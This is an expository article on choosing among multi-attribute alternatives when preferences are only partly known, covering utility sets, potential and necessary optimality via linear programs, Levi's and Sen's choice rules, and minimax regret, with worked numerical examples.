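# Potentially and necessarily optimal alternatives: choosing, and asking questions, when preferences are only partly known

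## Choosing with a set of utility functions instead of one

Decision analysis is the study of how to help people make hard choices in an orderly way. In the textbook method, the analyst (a person or a computer program) first finds the chooser's utility function, a rule u that gives higher numbers to options she prefers, and then recommends the option with the highest number. The second step is mostly arithmetic, but the first often fails because people can seldom describe their preferences exactly enough to determine a single function. Since the 1980s, analysts have also been able to keep every utility function that fits what the chooser has said so far, see which options are best under some of those functions and which are best under all of them, and ask another question only if the choice is still open.

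### Scores and weights

*Evaluating Sets of Multi-Attribute Alternatives with Uncertain Preferences* (Toffano, 2020) describes a flat by three attributes: its rent (1,400 euros), its size (60 square metres) and its distance from the city centre (2 kilometres). Each flat that a person could choose is an alternative, and 𝒜 is the set of all alternatives. If one flat is cheaper, larger and closer than another, comparing them is easy. Usually the cheaper flat is smaller or further out, and then someone has to say how much of one attribute makes up for how much of another.

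The most common tool for this is the additive utility function, which in its simplest form is a weighted sum:

u(a) = w₁x₁(a) + w₂x₂(a) + … + wₙxₙ(a)

Here xᵢ(a) is the score of alternative a on attribute i, with higher scores better, and the weights wᵢ are zero or positive and add up to 1. (A more general version replaces each product with a curve uᵢ(xᵢ(a)), so that the fiftieth square metre can count for less than the tenth.) The sum can fit a person's preferences only if how she trades some attributes against each other doesn't depend on the levels of the rest, a condition called preferential independence. Someone who would pay 50 euros more for a parking space in the suburbs, but not in the centre, violates this condition, and no weights will reproduce her choices.

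The meaning of a weight depends on the unit of measurement, so Toffano warns against reading weights as importance or asking people for them in those terms. Suppose one courier charges 20 euros and takes two hours, another charges 30 euros and takes one hour, and cost and time each get a weight of 0.5. If time is measured in seconds, the hour saved counts for 3,600 against a price difference of 10, so the fast courier wins. If time is measured in hours, it counts for 1 against 10, and the cheap courier wins. Rescaling every attribute to run from 0 to 1 removes the units, but the weights then depend on the best and worst scores in 𝒜, so adding one very expensive courier to the list changes what a weight of 0.5 on cost means. An analyst therefore learns little from hearing that cost and speed matter equally to someone.

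The classical remedy is a long structured interview, in which the analyst checks what form the utility function can take, estimates every parameter, and goes back to the person wherever her answers conflict. Toffano reports that experiments with real users have found this difficult and error-prone, partly because people's answers depend on the form of the question. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (Cailloux and Destercke, 2017) describes a 1988 study by the psychologist Amos Tversky and his colleagues about two programmes for a polluted beach. One cleans it completely for 750,000 dollars a year, and the other cleans it partly for 250,000. Of 104 subjects asked to choose between the programmes, 48% chose the complete clean-up. Another 170 subjects did a matching task, in which they saw one programme in full and the other with a number missing, and filled in the number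 that would make the two equally good. Only 12% gave figures that favoured the complete clean-up. The two procedures should reveal the same trade-off between money and a clean beach, but they don't. It is hard to say which comes closer to the subjects' real weights, and the subjects may not have had any.

### The utility set

A more modest approach is to ask for less. The analyst starts with all possible weights and throws out only those that contradict something the person has said. What remains is the utility set U, the set of all utility functions that fit her statements so far. If she prefers a to b, the weights must satisfy

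w₁(x₁(a) − x₁(b)) + … + wₙ(xₙ(a) − xₙ(b)) ≥ 0,

which is a linear inequality in the weights. A direct statement such as "w₁ is at least as large as w₂" is one too. A list of linear inequalities cuts out a flat-sided region, a polyhedron, so in this case U also has the name feasible polyhedron.

Cailloux and Destercke give a small example with three attributes, in which the analyst knows only that a person prefers (0, 0, 2) to (0, 4, 0). If her utility is a weighted sum, this means 2w₃ ≥ 4w₂, so the third weight is at least twice the second. Then (3, 0, 2) must be at least as good for her as (3, 4, 0), since the two differ in the same way as the first pair. But the analyst can't tell whether she prefers (1, 1, 1) or (0, 2, 2). Someone who puts all her weight on the first attribute would choose (1, 1, 1), someone who puts it all on the third would choose (0, 2, 2), and both are consistent with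 the known preference.

Analysts have studied such sets for four decades. ISMAUT (imprecisely specified multi-attribute utility theory), a method from 1984, turned a person's statements into linear inequalities and dropped the alternatives that these inequalities ruled out. Hazen's *Partial Information, Dominance, and Potential Optimality in Multiattribute Utility Theory* (1986) examined what one can conclude about actual alternatives when prior statements only partly specify the utility function. Athanassopoulos and Podinovski's *Dominance and potential optimality in multiple criteria decision analysis with imprecise information* (1997) covered weighted sums with arbitrary linear constraints on the weights.

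### Two readings of an incomplete preference

Suppose U contains one function that ranks flat a above flat b and another that ranks b above a. The person may have a single utility function that the analyst hasn't found yet, or she may have no settled preference between a and b. Cailloux and Destercke call the first case an absence of knowledge and the second a knowledge of absence.

Others draw this distinction a little differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) sorts gaps in a person's preferences by whether the person could close them in exactly one way (she just hasn't thought about it enough), in several ways, or not at all. Its example of the last kind is someone who can't say whether she prefers the destruction of the pyramids of Giza or the extinction of the giant panda. According to Gray's summary in *Optimization and Maximization*, the economist Amartya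 Sen separates tentative incompleteness, where the person has not yet definitively compared two options, from assertive incompleteness, where she denies that they are comparable.

This affects what the analyst may infer. Suppose he learns that the person likes nothing in the set {a, b, c} better than a. If she has a complete ranking, a must be at least as good for her as both b and c. If her preferences have real gaps, he can conclude only that she doesn't prefer b or c to a. Whether there are gaps also affects how long it makes sense to keep asking questions. When there is a single function to find, every correct answer either narrows U or confirms something the analyst could already have worked out. With real gaps, some questions have no correct answer, and pressing for one may produce noise.

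There is some evidence that people's preferences are incomplete. In *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, Nielsen and Rigotti (2022) found that about 40% of their subjects expressed incomplete preferences between monetary gambles, though not often. They attributed this more to imprecise tastes than to imprecise beliefs about the odds. Subjects whom they forced to choose were less consistent. *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (2021) reports an experiment without risk, in which subjects could pick several alternatives from the same menu, so that the experimenters could tell "equally good" from "can't compare". The choices of nearly 60% of subjects fit well with at least one of three models in which people maximise a stable preference that may have ties, gaps or both. The other subjects' choices did not fit any of the three well. Most elicitation methods assume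 that a person has one hidden utility function, which seems to be little more than a serviceable approximation for many choices.

The person has to choose even if she hasn't finished judging the alternatives, which Sen (1997), in *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, calls "decisional inescapability". But the person may not need to finish. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, someone who knows which of five objects she likes best doesn't need to rank the other four.

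### Representing a preference that has gaps

A set of utility functions may also be able to describe a preference that itself has gaps, rather than one that is only partly known. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, whose 1944 book founded modern utility theory, assumed that preferences are complete, meaning that for any two options a person either prefers one or finds them equally good. They admitted that one might doubt this assumption and said that dropping it would lead to "a many-dimensional vector concept of utility", but they didn't work out such a theory.

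Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, dropped this assumption in a theory of preferences over lotteries, which are lists of prizes with a probability for each. Aumann looked for a single function u that respects the preferences the person does have. If she prefers lottery p to lottery q, then p has the higher expected utility, and if she finds them equally good, their expected utilities are equal. The converse doesn't hold, because u gives every lottery a number and so also ranks pairs that she can't rank. Nobody can tell from u alone which of its rankings are hers. (Aumann published a correction in 1964, because one of the theorems needed a stronger assumption.) Evren (2012), in *Scalarization Methods and Expected Multi-Utility Representations*, explains that maximising such a function leads to a lottery to which she prefers no other on offer, but can't recover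 all the lotteries she might reasonably choose.

Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, used a set of functions to get the other direction too. Their representation is

p is at least as good as q if and only if E_p(u) ≥ E_q(u) for all u in U,

where E_p(u) is the expected utility of p under u. They proved that, for a wide class of prize spaces, a transitive preference has such a representation exactly when it meets two conditions. Independence requires that mixing p and q with the same third lottery, in the same proportions, leaves their order unchanged. Continuity requires that preferences carry over to limits. Completeness isn't on the list. The set U is not quite unique, as one can rescale its functions, add constants to them or include weighted mixtures of them without changing the preference, but apart from changes of this sort (and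 their limits) the preference fixes it.

A set U of utility functions can distinguish indifference from an inability to compare. A person is indifferent between two options if every function in U gives them equal values. She can't compare them if one function favours the first and another favours the second; *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) says that she then "reserves a judgment". If she is indifferent, adding ten euros to one option should make her prefer it. If she can't compare the options, the ten euros will often make no difference, because a function that strongly favoured the other option still does.

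The same formula applies to flats as well as lotteries. Expected utility adds up probabilities times the utilities of prizes, and the additive function adds up weights times scores, so a set of weight vectors can be used for scored alternatives in the way a set of utility functions is used for lotteries. The set U can also describe a committee, with one function for each member. The calculations are the same under both readings of incompleteness. An analyst who believes in a hidden utility function takes U as a list of candidates for it. One who doesn't can take the comparisons that come out the same under every function in U as the part of the preference about which the person is confident, an interpretation that *Revealed Convex Preference* (2026) also mentions.

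### Dominance, and five alternatives to compute with

The simplest of those calculations is a test for dominance. Alternative a dominates alternative b if u(a) is at least u(b) for every u in U, and greater for some u in U. The person then loses nothing by choosing a over b, whichever function in U is the right one.

In a small example with two attributes and five alternatives, A to E, the person has not yet said anything about her weights. The utility function is u = w × first score + (1 − w) × second score, where w can be any number from 0 to 1. Since w is the only unknown, U is the interval [0, 1], and the utility of each alternative is a straight line in w, from its second score at w = 0 to its first score at w = 1.

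| Alternative | First score | Second score | u(w) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 | 2 + 8w |
| B | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| C | 2 | 10 | 10 − 8w |
| D | 4 | 8 | 8 − 4w |
| E | 6 | 6 | 6 |

B dominates E, because B's utility is 7 and E's is 6 whatever w is. This is the only case of dominance among the five. The lines for every other pair cross between w = 0 and w = 1, so each alternative in the pair is better for some weights.

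Because the definition requires only "greater for some u", one alternative can dominate another and still tie with it under other functions in the set. For example, A dominates a sixth alternative with scores (10, 1), but at w = 1 both have utility 10, and a person who cared only about the first attribute would have no reason to prefer A. Evren makes the general point about the representation of Dubra and colleagues: a function in the set may give equal values to two lotteries even though the person strictly prefers one of them, so maximising that function alone can lead her to choose the one she likes less.

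Dominance compares alternatives two at a time, but the person wants the best of the whole set. An alternative is potentially optimal if it is best in 𝒜, ties allowed, under at least one u in U, and necessarily optimal if it is best, ties allowed, under every u in U. If a necessarily optimal alternative exists, the person can choose it without anyone learning her exact weights. Otherwise, the analyst repeats three steps: compute which alternatives are still potentially optimal, ask the person which of two alternatives she prefers, and remove from U every function that contradicts her answer. The analyst stops when one alternative is best under every remaining function, or close enough to best that another question isn't worth the person's time.

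## Potentially optimal alternatives and how to find them

Dominance rules out only E of the five alternatives, but D can be ruled out too. For any w, the best alternative is the one with the highest line. This is C for w up to 3/8, B from 3/8 to 5/8, and A from 5/8 upwards. D's line is never the highest, so whatever the person's weights are, one of the others is better for her.

With two attributes, a sketch of the lines is enough to see this. With eight attributes and 200 flats the analyst needs a calculation. In symbols, alternative a is potentially optimal if

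there is a u in U such that, for every b in 𝒜, u(a) ≥ u(b).

Ties aside, a is undominated if

for every b in 𝒜 other than a, there is a u in U such that u(a) > u(b).

In *How to Choose Among Choice Functions*, a paper on choice with uncertain probabilities, Bradley points out that conditions like being undominated and being potentially optimal differ only in the order of "there is" and "for every" and in the strictness of the inequality. An undominated alternative may beat one rival under some weights and another under different weights, whereas a potentially optimal alternative must be at least as good as all its rivals under the same weights.

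### The linear program

A linear program is the problem of making a linear expression as large or as small as possible when the unknowns must satisfy linear inequalities. Standard software solves even large ones quickly. To test alternative a, the analyst adds an unknown δ, the margin by which a beats its strongest rival, and solves

maximise δ

subject to u(a) − u(b) ≥ δ for every b in 𝒜 other than a, with u in U.

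If utility is a weighted sum, the unknowns are the weights and δ, and "u in U" stands for the linear conditions that define the feasible polyhedron. (Without the requirement that the weights add up to 1, the analyst could set every weight to zero. All alternatives would then tie at zero, and all would pass the test.)

If the largest δ is zero or more, a is potentially optimal, and the solution includes weights under which it is best. If the largest δ is positive, a is strictly potentially optimal, meaning it is better than every other alternative under those weights. If the largest δ is negative, a is never best, and −δ is the amount by which it falls short of the best alternative under the weights most favorable to a.

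For D, the four constraints are

6 − 12w ≥ δ (against A)

1 − 4w ≥ δ (against B)

4w − 2 ≥ δ (against C)

2 − 4w ≥ δ (against E).

As w increases, D's margin over B, 1 − 4w, falls and its margin over C, 4w − 2, rises. The smaller of the two is largest where they are equal, at w = 3/8. Both are −1/2 there, and the other two margins are positive, so the largest δ is −1/2. The same calculation for the other alternatives gives this table.

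| Alternative | Largest δ | Where δ is largest | Where the alternative is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | w = 1 | w ≥ 5/8 |
| B | 1 | w = 1/2 | 3/8 ≤ w ≤ 5/8 |
| C | 2 | w = 0 | w ≤ 3/8 |
| D | −1/2 | w = 3/8 | nowhere |
| E | −1 | any w from 3/8 to 5/8 | nowhere |

A large δ does not mean that an alternative should be recommended. Alternative A has the largest δ in the table, but only because someone who cares only about the first attribute would like it very much.

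Testing an alternative against all its rivals at once need not be harder than comparing alternatives in pairs. Kikuti, Cozman and Shirota Filho (2010) showed this in *Sequential decision making with partially ordered preferences*, correcting a belief they found in the literature on uncertain probabilities, where the mathematics is the same. The test for potential optimality takes one program for each alternative, while pairwise comparison of n alternatives can take up to n² − n. For 200 flats, that is 200 programs instead of up to 39,800, although each of the 200 has more constraints. The analyst also doesn't have to list the corners of the feasible polyhedron, which can be very numerous.

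### A mixture that beats D

No single alternative dominates D, but B and C together rule it out. An equal mixture of B (7, 7) and C (2, 10) scores (4.5, 8.5), half a point more than D (4, 8) on each attribute. Since utility is a weighted sum, the mixture's utility is the average of u(B) and u(C), and it is half a point higher than u(D) for every w. The larger of u(B) and u(C) is at least as large as their average, so for every w, at least one of B and C beats D by half a point or more. The analyst needs to know w to tell which one does, but he can already set D aside.

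Other proportions work too. If B's share of the mixture is p, the mixture scores (2 + 5p, 10 − 3p), which beats D on both attributes whenever p is between 2/5 and 2/3. The smaller of the two advantages is largest at p = 1/2, where it equals 1/2. The linear program gave the same number for D, with the opposite sign.

The agreement comes from duality. Every linear program has a dual, a second program built from the same numbers, and if the first has a best value, the dual has the same one. Here the unknowns of the dual are a number t and the shares λ_b of the rivals in a mixture, which are zero or positive and add up to 1. When the person has not yet said anything about her weights, the dual is

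minimise t

subject to xᵢ(a) − Σ λ_b xᵢ(b) ≤ t for every attribute i.

A negative t means that the mixture beats a on every attribute. Once the person has answered some questions, the mixture has to beat a only under the weights consistent with her answers, so it may be worse on some attributes. Software that solves one of the two programs normally returns the other's solution too, so the analyst gets the reason for a result as well as the result. He can tell the person that whenever she would prefer D to B, she would prefer C to D.

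The general theorem assumes that 𝒜 is finite, that utility is linear in the weights, and that the set of possible weights is closed, bounded and convex (meaning that it contains everything in between any two of its members). Under these conditions, a is not potentially optimal if and only if some mixture of the other alternatives has a higher utility than a under every u in U. In *Dominance and potential optimality in multiple criteria decision analysis with imprecise information*, Athanassopoulos and Podinovski obtained the dominating mixture from a pair of dual programs, where earlier results had covered only special cases. They also compared it with its counterpart in data envelopment analysis, a method that rates, for example, bank branches against weighted combinations of other branches. A combined branch might be a realistic target for a manager, but a person choosing a flat can't rent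 half of B and half of C. For flats, the mixture serves only to prove that an alternative is not potentially optimal, and the person still has to choose B or C.

A feasible polyhedron is always convex, but a committee's set of functions may not be. Suppose U contains just two functions, one for a member with w = 0 and one for a member with w = 1. C is best for one member and A for the other, so B is not potentially optimal. Yet no mixture of the other alternatives beats B for both members, because it would have to score more than 7 on each attribute. The two scores of each of A, C, D and E add up to 12, so those of any mixture do too. Whether B is a candidate therefore depends on whether the committee counts weightings between its members' own.

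### Other forms of the utility function

In *Partial Information, Dominance, and Potential Optimality in Multiattribute Utility Theory*, Hazen studied three forms of utility function: additive with unknown weights, multiplicative with unknown constants, and additive where only the order of the alternatives has meaning. For each, he examined whether the person's statements are consistent, when they imply that one alternative is at least as good as another, and when an alternative can be best. His example was a well-known study of where to site a nuclear plant. He also derived a relationship between dominance and potential optimality for the two additive forms.

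The multiplicative form causes trouble because it is a product of terms such as 1 + kᵢuᵢ(xᵢ). The unknown constants multiply one another, so the average of two functions of this form is usually not of the same form. The utility set therefore need not be convex, and an alternative can be like B in the two-member committee, which is never best even though no mixture beats it.

The multilinear form is more general than the multiplicative one but easier to handle. It has a separate coefficient for every combination of attributes, so it can represent someone who would pay for a parking space in the suburbs but not in the centre. *A Hybrid Approach to Reasoning with Partially Elicited Preference Models* (Ha and Haddawy, 2013) assumes that the analyst already knows how the person values each attribute by itself and only the coefficients are missing. Utility is linear in these coefficients, so the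 linear program and the mixture theorem still apply. But n attributes require 2ⁿ − 1 coefficients (7 for three attributes, 1,023 for ten), and the person would have to make a great many comparisons to determine them.

Ha and Haddawy give two tests for potential optimality and call them equivalent, but D passes the first and fails the second. The first compares an alternative with each rival separately. The second also considers weighted sums of the differences between the alternative and its rivals, and D fails it because its differences from B, (−3, 1), and from C, (2, −2), add up to (−1, −1). Apart from ties, the second test is the correct one. A program that used only the first would keep D on the list and might go on asking questions about it.

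Ruling out D also depends on the example's assumption that the utility curves are straight lines. Suppose the analyst knows only that a higher score is never worse, and that the person's utility is a sum of one curve for each attribute. She might need at least 4 on the first attribute and at least 8 on the second, and not care about anything beyond that. If each requirement is worth one point, D gets two points and every other alternative gets one. The same construction makes any alternative best unless some rival matches or beats it on every attribute. So if the curves are otherwise unrestricted, testing for potential optimality rules out hardly any alternatives that a plain comparison of scores would keep. It rules out more only when the analyst has assumed or learned something about the shape of the curves.

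### When the scores are uncertain too

So far the analyst has known every score exactly. For a flat, however, he may know the rent to the euro but have only a rough idea of the noise at night. If both the weights wᵢ and the scores xᵢ(a) are unknown, their product makes the problem bilinear, meaning that it is linear in either set of unknowns when the other is fixed. Bilinear problems are in general much harder than linear ones.

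The problem stays easy in the common case where each score lies somewhere in an interval and the scores vary independently. Since no weight is negative, a compares best with its rivals when its own scores are at the top of their intervals and its rivals' scores are at the bottom of theirs, whatever the weights are. The analyst puts in these numbers and solves the ordinary program. If every score in the example could be wrong by up to 0.3, the test for D would use (4.3, 8.3) for D, (6.7, 6.7) for B and (1.7, 9.7) for C. The largest δ for D would rise from −0.5 to 0.1, so D would be potentially optimal.

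An error of up to e in every score can raise the largest δ by 2e, so errors of a quarter of a point are enough to bring D back to a tie. If an alternative's largest δ is only slightly negative, the analyst should therefore check the measurements before dropping it. This calculation assumes that the errors can favour D and hurt B and C at the same time. If one surveyor overrated every flat by the same amount, the differences between the flats would be correct and D would still be ruled out.

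If the scores are linked, the analyst can sometimes remove the products by treating yᵢ(a) = wᵢxᵢ(a) as a new unknown. A bound such as 3 ≤ xᵢ(a) ≤ 5 becomes 3wᵢ ≤ yᵢ(a) ≤ 5wᵢ, which is linear. A statement that one flat is at least as quiet as another also becomes a linear inequality. The substitution fails when a constraint links scores on different attributes, because these have different weights. Kikuti and colleagues use a similar substitution for decision trees, replacing products of probabilities with the probabilities of joint events. *Concepts for Decision Making under Severe Uncertainty* (Jansen, Schollmeyer and Augustin, 2018) describes earlier work by Danielson and Ekenberg that used bilinear as well as linear optimisation when statements about both utilities and probabilities were vague.

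When both the utilities of outcomes and the probabilities of events are uncertain, dominance is easier to check than potential optimality. Jansen, Schollmeyer and Augustin (2022), in *Multi-Target Decision Making under Conditions of Severe Uncertainty*, proved that two options can be compared by solving one linear program for each corner of the set of probabilities. If one option is at least as good as the other at every corner, it is at least as good everywhere in between. Checking the corners is not enough to rule out potential optimality. In the five-alternative example, B is three points worse than the best alternative at both corners, w = 0 and w = 1, but it is the best alternative in the middle.

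### The smallest subset that loses nothing

Suppose somebody else rents flat B. At w = 1/2, the remaining four alternatives all have a utility of 6. D and E are now potentially optimal, with a largest δ of zero, but only at this point, where A and C are just as good. A and C are strictly potentially optimal. The person can ignore D and E, since A or C always gives her the highest available utility.

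Toffano and Wilson (2022) studied when this kind of pruning is safe in *Minimality and comparison of sets of multi-attribute vectors*. They call a subset of 𝒜 equivalent to 𝒜 if, for every u in U, the best alternative in the subset has the same utility as the best in 𝒜. In one of their examples, five hotels in Paris have scores for location and cleanliness of (11, 1), (10, 4), (7, 5), (6, 6) and (4, 7). The user has said she prefers a hotel with scores (10, 4) to one with (11, 2), so the weight on location is at most 2/3. Four of the five hotels are undominated, and three are potentially optimal. Only (10, 4) and (4, 7) are strictly potentially optimal. The hotel with (6, 6) is best only when the weight on location is exactly 1/3, where it ties with both of them.

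If no two alternatives have the same utility under every u in U, any equivalent subset must contain all the strictly potentially optimal alternatives, because each is the only best one under some u. The analyst should first delete all but one copy of any duplicated alternative, because two identical flats give each other a δ of at most zero, and a program that kept only positive values would throw out both. The strictly potentially optimal alternatives may not form an equivalent subset by themselves. Toffano and Wilson give a case with three utility functions and three alternatives, where a and b tie for best under one function, b and c under another, and c and a under the third. No alternative is ever the only best one, so the set of strictly potentially optimal alternatives is empty. Any two of the three alternatives form an equivalent subset, and no pair is better than the others.

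They proved that this can't happen if any two alternatives that have the same utility throughout some small region of U have the same utility everywhere in U. Weighted sums satisfy this condition when the set of weights is convex, and so do utility functions that are polynomials in the weights. Under this condition, the strictly potentially optimal alternatives are the unique smallest subset equivalent to 𝒜.

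This is because ties between different alternatives occur only on thin slices of U, such as a point on a line or a line in a plane. Suppose a is best only where it ties with another alternative. Arbitrarily close to any such point, there are weights without ties at which a different alternative is the only best one. Since utilities change continuously and there are finitely many alternatives, one of those others must also be best at the original point, so a is not needed. An alternative belongs to the smallest subset exactly when the region where it is best has some thickness, as the three intervals for A, B and C do.

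The analyst can therefore go through the list in any order, delete each alternative that the remaining ones make superfluous, and always end with the same subset. He can also prune one letting agency's list, add the flats from another agency and prune again, and get the same result as if he had started with both lists together.

The guarantee covers only the alternatives available when he made the calculation. If somebody rents C, flat D becomes the single best choice for anyone with w below 1/4. An analyst should therefore keep deleted flats on file when the remaining ones may be rented to someone else.

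### Levi's rule and Sen's rule

Philosophers disagree about whether someone could rationally choose an option like D if, after thinking about the decision, she still has several ways of evaluating the options and can't rule any of them out. Sen (2016), in *Reason and Justice*, argues that she may choose any maximal option, meaning one that no other available option is better than. Isaac Levi holds that she may choose only an option that is best on at least one of the evaluations she can't rule out. He calls such options E-admissible (the E stands for expectation). D is maximal but not E-admissible.

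Sen's example is a man named Ashraf, who can prevent one of two terrorist acts but not both. One would destroy the ancient city of Nineveh without killing anyone, and the other would kill a thousand people somewhere else. Sen thinks that even after all possible reasoning, Ashraf may be unable to rank the two, even as equally bad. Neither choice is then optimal, because neither is at least as good as the other. Both are maximal, which is enough for him to act on either. Someone who insists on finding a best option may never choose, like Buridan's ass, which starved between two haystacks because it couldn't tell which was better.

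This is a good argument against demanding an optimum, but it doesn't favour Sen's rule over Levi's. Apart from ties, the two rules can differ only when there are three or more options. With two, an option that ranks above its only rival on some evaluation is also best on that evaluation, so Levi would also let Ashraf choose either.

Levi (2006), in *Obligation and Permission When There Is a Second Best*, imagines two allied leaders, George and Tony, who must agree on what to do about the Iraq War. George wants to stay the course, Tony wants to cut and run, and both rank a phased withdrawal second. They value the possible outcomes alike but disagree about the probabilities. Suppose each man's favourite option has an expected utility of 1 for him and his least favourite 0. If phased withdrawal has an expected utility of 0.4 for both, it also gets 0.4 under any weighted average of their views,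 while one of the other options gets at least 0.5. Levi's rule forbids it because it is never best. If its expected utility is 0.6 for both, it is best under an equal weighting, so the rule permits it. Sen's rule permits it in both cases, which Levi considers too lax because it does not distinguish a good compromise from a poor one.

He treats a compromise as inadmissible if and only if it is closer to the worst than to the best for both men, which is a little too simple. That condition is sufficient but not necessary. If phased withdrawal is worth 0.1 to George and 0.8 to Tony, an equal weighting gives it 0.45 and each of the others 0.5, and it loses under every other weighting too, so it is inadmissible even though it is closer to the best for Tony. A compromise is admissible if and only if its two utilities add up to at least 1.

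Levi's verdict on good compromises also assumes that averages of the two men's views are permissible. He argues that an average preserves every comparison on which they agree, and that leaving averages out means closing one's mind to views that nobody has refuted. The statisticians Seidenfeld, Kadane and Schervish accept E-admissibility but don't require averages to be permissible. Levi reports their proof that when two people disagree about values as well as probabilities, no proper average of their expected utilities preserves everything they agree on. Without the averages, a good compromise can be acceptable to everybody without being anybody's first choice, like B in the two-member committee.

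The main argument for Sen's rule is consistency. If someone may choose steak when the alternative is fish, and may choose it when the alternative is chicken, it seems that she may choose it when all three are on the menu. Bradley calls this union consistency and shows that Levi's rule violates it. His example offers three bets on a coin of unknown bias. One pays 10 pounds on heads and loses 5 on tails, another does the reverse, and the last pays nothing either way. The last bet is E-admissible against each of the others separately, but with all three on offer it never has the highest expected value. Maximality satisfies union consistency because it depends only on comparisons between pairs. Levi accepts that his rule violates it and concludes that what a person may choose depends strongly on what else is available.

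The strength of this objection depends on what U represents. If the person has a single utility function that the analyst hasn't found yet, the violation is harmless. D beats B only if w is below 1/4 and beats C only if w is above 1/2, so D may be better than either one but can't be better than both. If she chooses D, she loses at least half a point whatever w is. If her preferences have real gaps, there may be no true w. Nobody can then name an alternative she should have chosen instead of D, and Sen's more permissive rule is easier to defend.

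If the person may toss a coin to choose between B and C, and she values gambles by their expected utility, the toss is itself an option that is better than D under every u in U, so D is no longer maximal. Bradley notes that the two rules coincide whenever all such mixtures are available, which follows from a lemma by the game theorist David Pearce. He doesn't count this in favour of Levi's rule, because he sees no reason why an option should be unacceptable in the actual set just because it would be unacceptable in a larger one. The expected-utility condition is also restrictive, since weights that describe how someone trades rent against size may not describe how she feels about gambles. The proof that D is never best doesn't need this condition, because it uses the mixture only to calculate an average.

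A stronger reason to hesitate before discarding every alternative that is never best is that one of them may have the smallest worst-case shortfall. In Bradley's example, the safe bet, which pays nothing, is not best for any bias of the coin. Depending on the bias, its expected value can fall short of the best bet's by up to 10 pounds, while the shortfall for each of the other two bets can reach 15. A rule that minimizes the largest possible shortfall therefore picks only the safe bet. An analyst who can keep asking questions until he knows which alternative is best can safely consider only the potentially optimal ones. If he may have to stop early, he should keep the others until he has worked out how much worse than the best alternative each choice could be for the person.

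## Necessarily optimal alternatives, regret and the rule for stopping

An analyst can stop asking questions once one alternative is best under every utility function in U. In symbols, alternative a is necessarily optimal if

for every u in U and every b in 𝒜, u(a) ≥ u(b).

To test a, he takes each rival b in turn and solves the linear program

minimise u(a) − u(b), with u in U.

If every minimum is zero or more, a is necessarily optimal. If the minimum for some rival b is negative, the solution includes weights under which b is better than a. The analyst can check each rival separately, unlike in the test for potential optimality, because a has to be at least as good as each of them under all weights.

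A necessarily optimal alternative is best under all allowed weights, so the analyst can pick any allowed weights, find the best alternative under them, and test only that one. In the five-alternative example, where w can be anywhere from 0 to 1, only B is best at w = 1/2. The minima for B are −3 against A, −3 against C, −1 against D and 1 against E, so B fails and no alternative is necessarily optimal. For 200 flats, this method takes at most 199 small programs, unless several flats tie for best at the chosen weights.

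Before the person has said anything, there is usually no necessarily optimal alternative, because U includes functions that put all the weight on a single attribute. A flat is then necessarily optimal only if no other flat is cheaper, larger or closer to the centre, and in that case the person can choose it without an analyst's help. O'Mahony and Wilson (2013), in *Sorted-Pareto Dominance and Qualitative Notions of Optimality*, generated 900 random problems in which the analyst knows only the order of the cost levels (low, medium, high, for example), and U contains every way of assigning numbers to the levels that keeps this order. Their averages imply that only nine of the 900 problems had a necessarily optimal alternative. The average number of potentially optimal alternatives ranged from about 7 to 68, depending on the size of the problem and the number of levels.

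### Settling the choice without settling the weights

If only one alternative is potentially optimal, it is also necessarily optimal. Since 𝒜 is finite, each u in U has at least one best alternative, which is potentially optimal by definition. If only one alternative is potentially optimal, it must therefore be best under every u in U.

The converse fails because of ties. Suppose the person says she prefers B to A and B to C. These answers give 7 ≥ 2 + 8w and 7 ≥ 10 − 8w, so w is between 3/8 and 5/8. B is best throughout this interval, so it is necessarily optimal. But A also has a utility of 7 at w = 5/8, and so does C at w = 3/8, so both are still potentially optimal. Such ties are common because an analyst who records "she prefers B to A" as u(B) ≥ u(A) keeps the weights at which the two are equal, and A may still tie for best there. If his program stops only when a single potentially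 optimal alternative remains, it may keep asking questions when it could already recommend B.

The analyst still knows little about w. The first attribute may have three fifths of the weight of the second, or five thirds. He can't rank any two of the other four alternatives, because their order is C, D, E, A if w is below 1/2 and A, E, D, C if it is above. A may be the second-best alternative or the worst. But the person wanted to know which alternative to choose, and the analyst already knows that it is B.

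The exact weights matter more when the alternatives are likely to change. In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) asked people to compare possible results of a policy for allocating donor hearts, such as different mixes of survival after transplants and deaths on the waiting list. Which results are feasible depends on the supply of organs, the patients and medical practice, so the researchers estimated the weights, using about 40 questions per participant. With a fixed list of n alternatives, n − 1 correct answers are always enough to find the best one. The analyst asks the person to compare the first two alternatives, then the one she prefers with the third, and so on through the list. His calculations often let him stop sooner. In the example, he needed two answers instead of four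 because he had already worked out that D and E are never best.

### How much a choice could cost

If the analyst has to make a recommendation before any alternative is necessarily optimal, he can at least limit the damage. Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues (2006), in *Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion*, define the pairwise maximum regret of choosing a instead of b as

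R(a, b) = the largest value of u(b) − u(a) over all u in U.

The maximum regret of a is the largest R(a, b) over all b in 𝒜. Since b can be a itself, the maximum regret is never negative. It is the most that the person could lose if an adversary picked her utility function from U after the analyst had recommended a. Minimax regret is the smallest maximum regret of any alternative, and the minimax regret rule recommends an alternative with that maximum regret. The statistician Leonard Savage introduced the idea for decisions in which the state of the world is uncertain. Boutilier and colleagues apply it to an analyst's uncertainty about somebody else's utility function.

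The largest value of u(b) − u(a) is the negative of the smallest value of u(a) − u(b). So the minima in the test for necessary optimality are all at least 0 exactly when no R(a, b) is positive. An alternative is therefore necessarily optimal if and only if its maximum regret is 0, and the analyst can use the same linear programs to test for necessary optimality and to compute maximum regret.

This table gives the regrets for the example before the person has answered any questions. Each row is a choice, and each column is the alternative she could have had instead.

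| Choice | A | B | C | D | E | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 5 | 8 | 6 | 4 | 8 |
| B | 3 | 0 | 3 | 1 | −1 | 3 |
| C | 8 | 5 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| D | 6 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| E | 4 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 4 |

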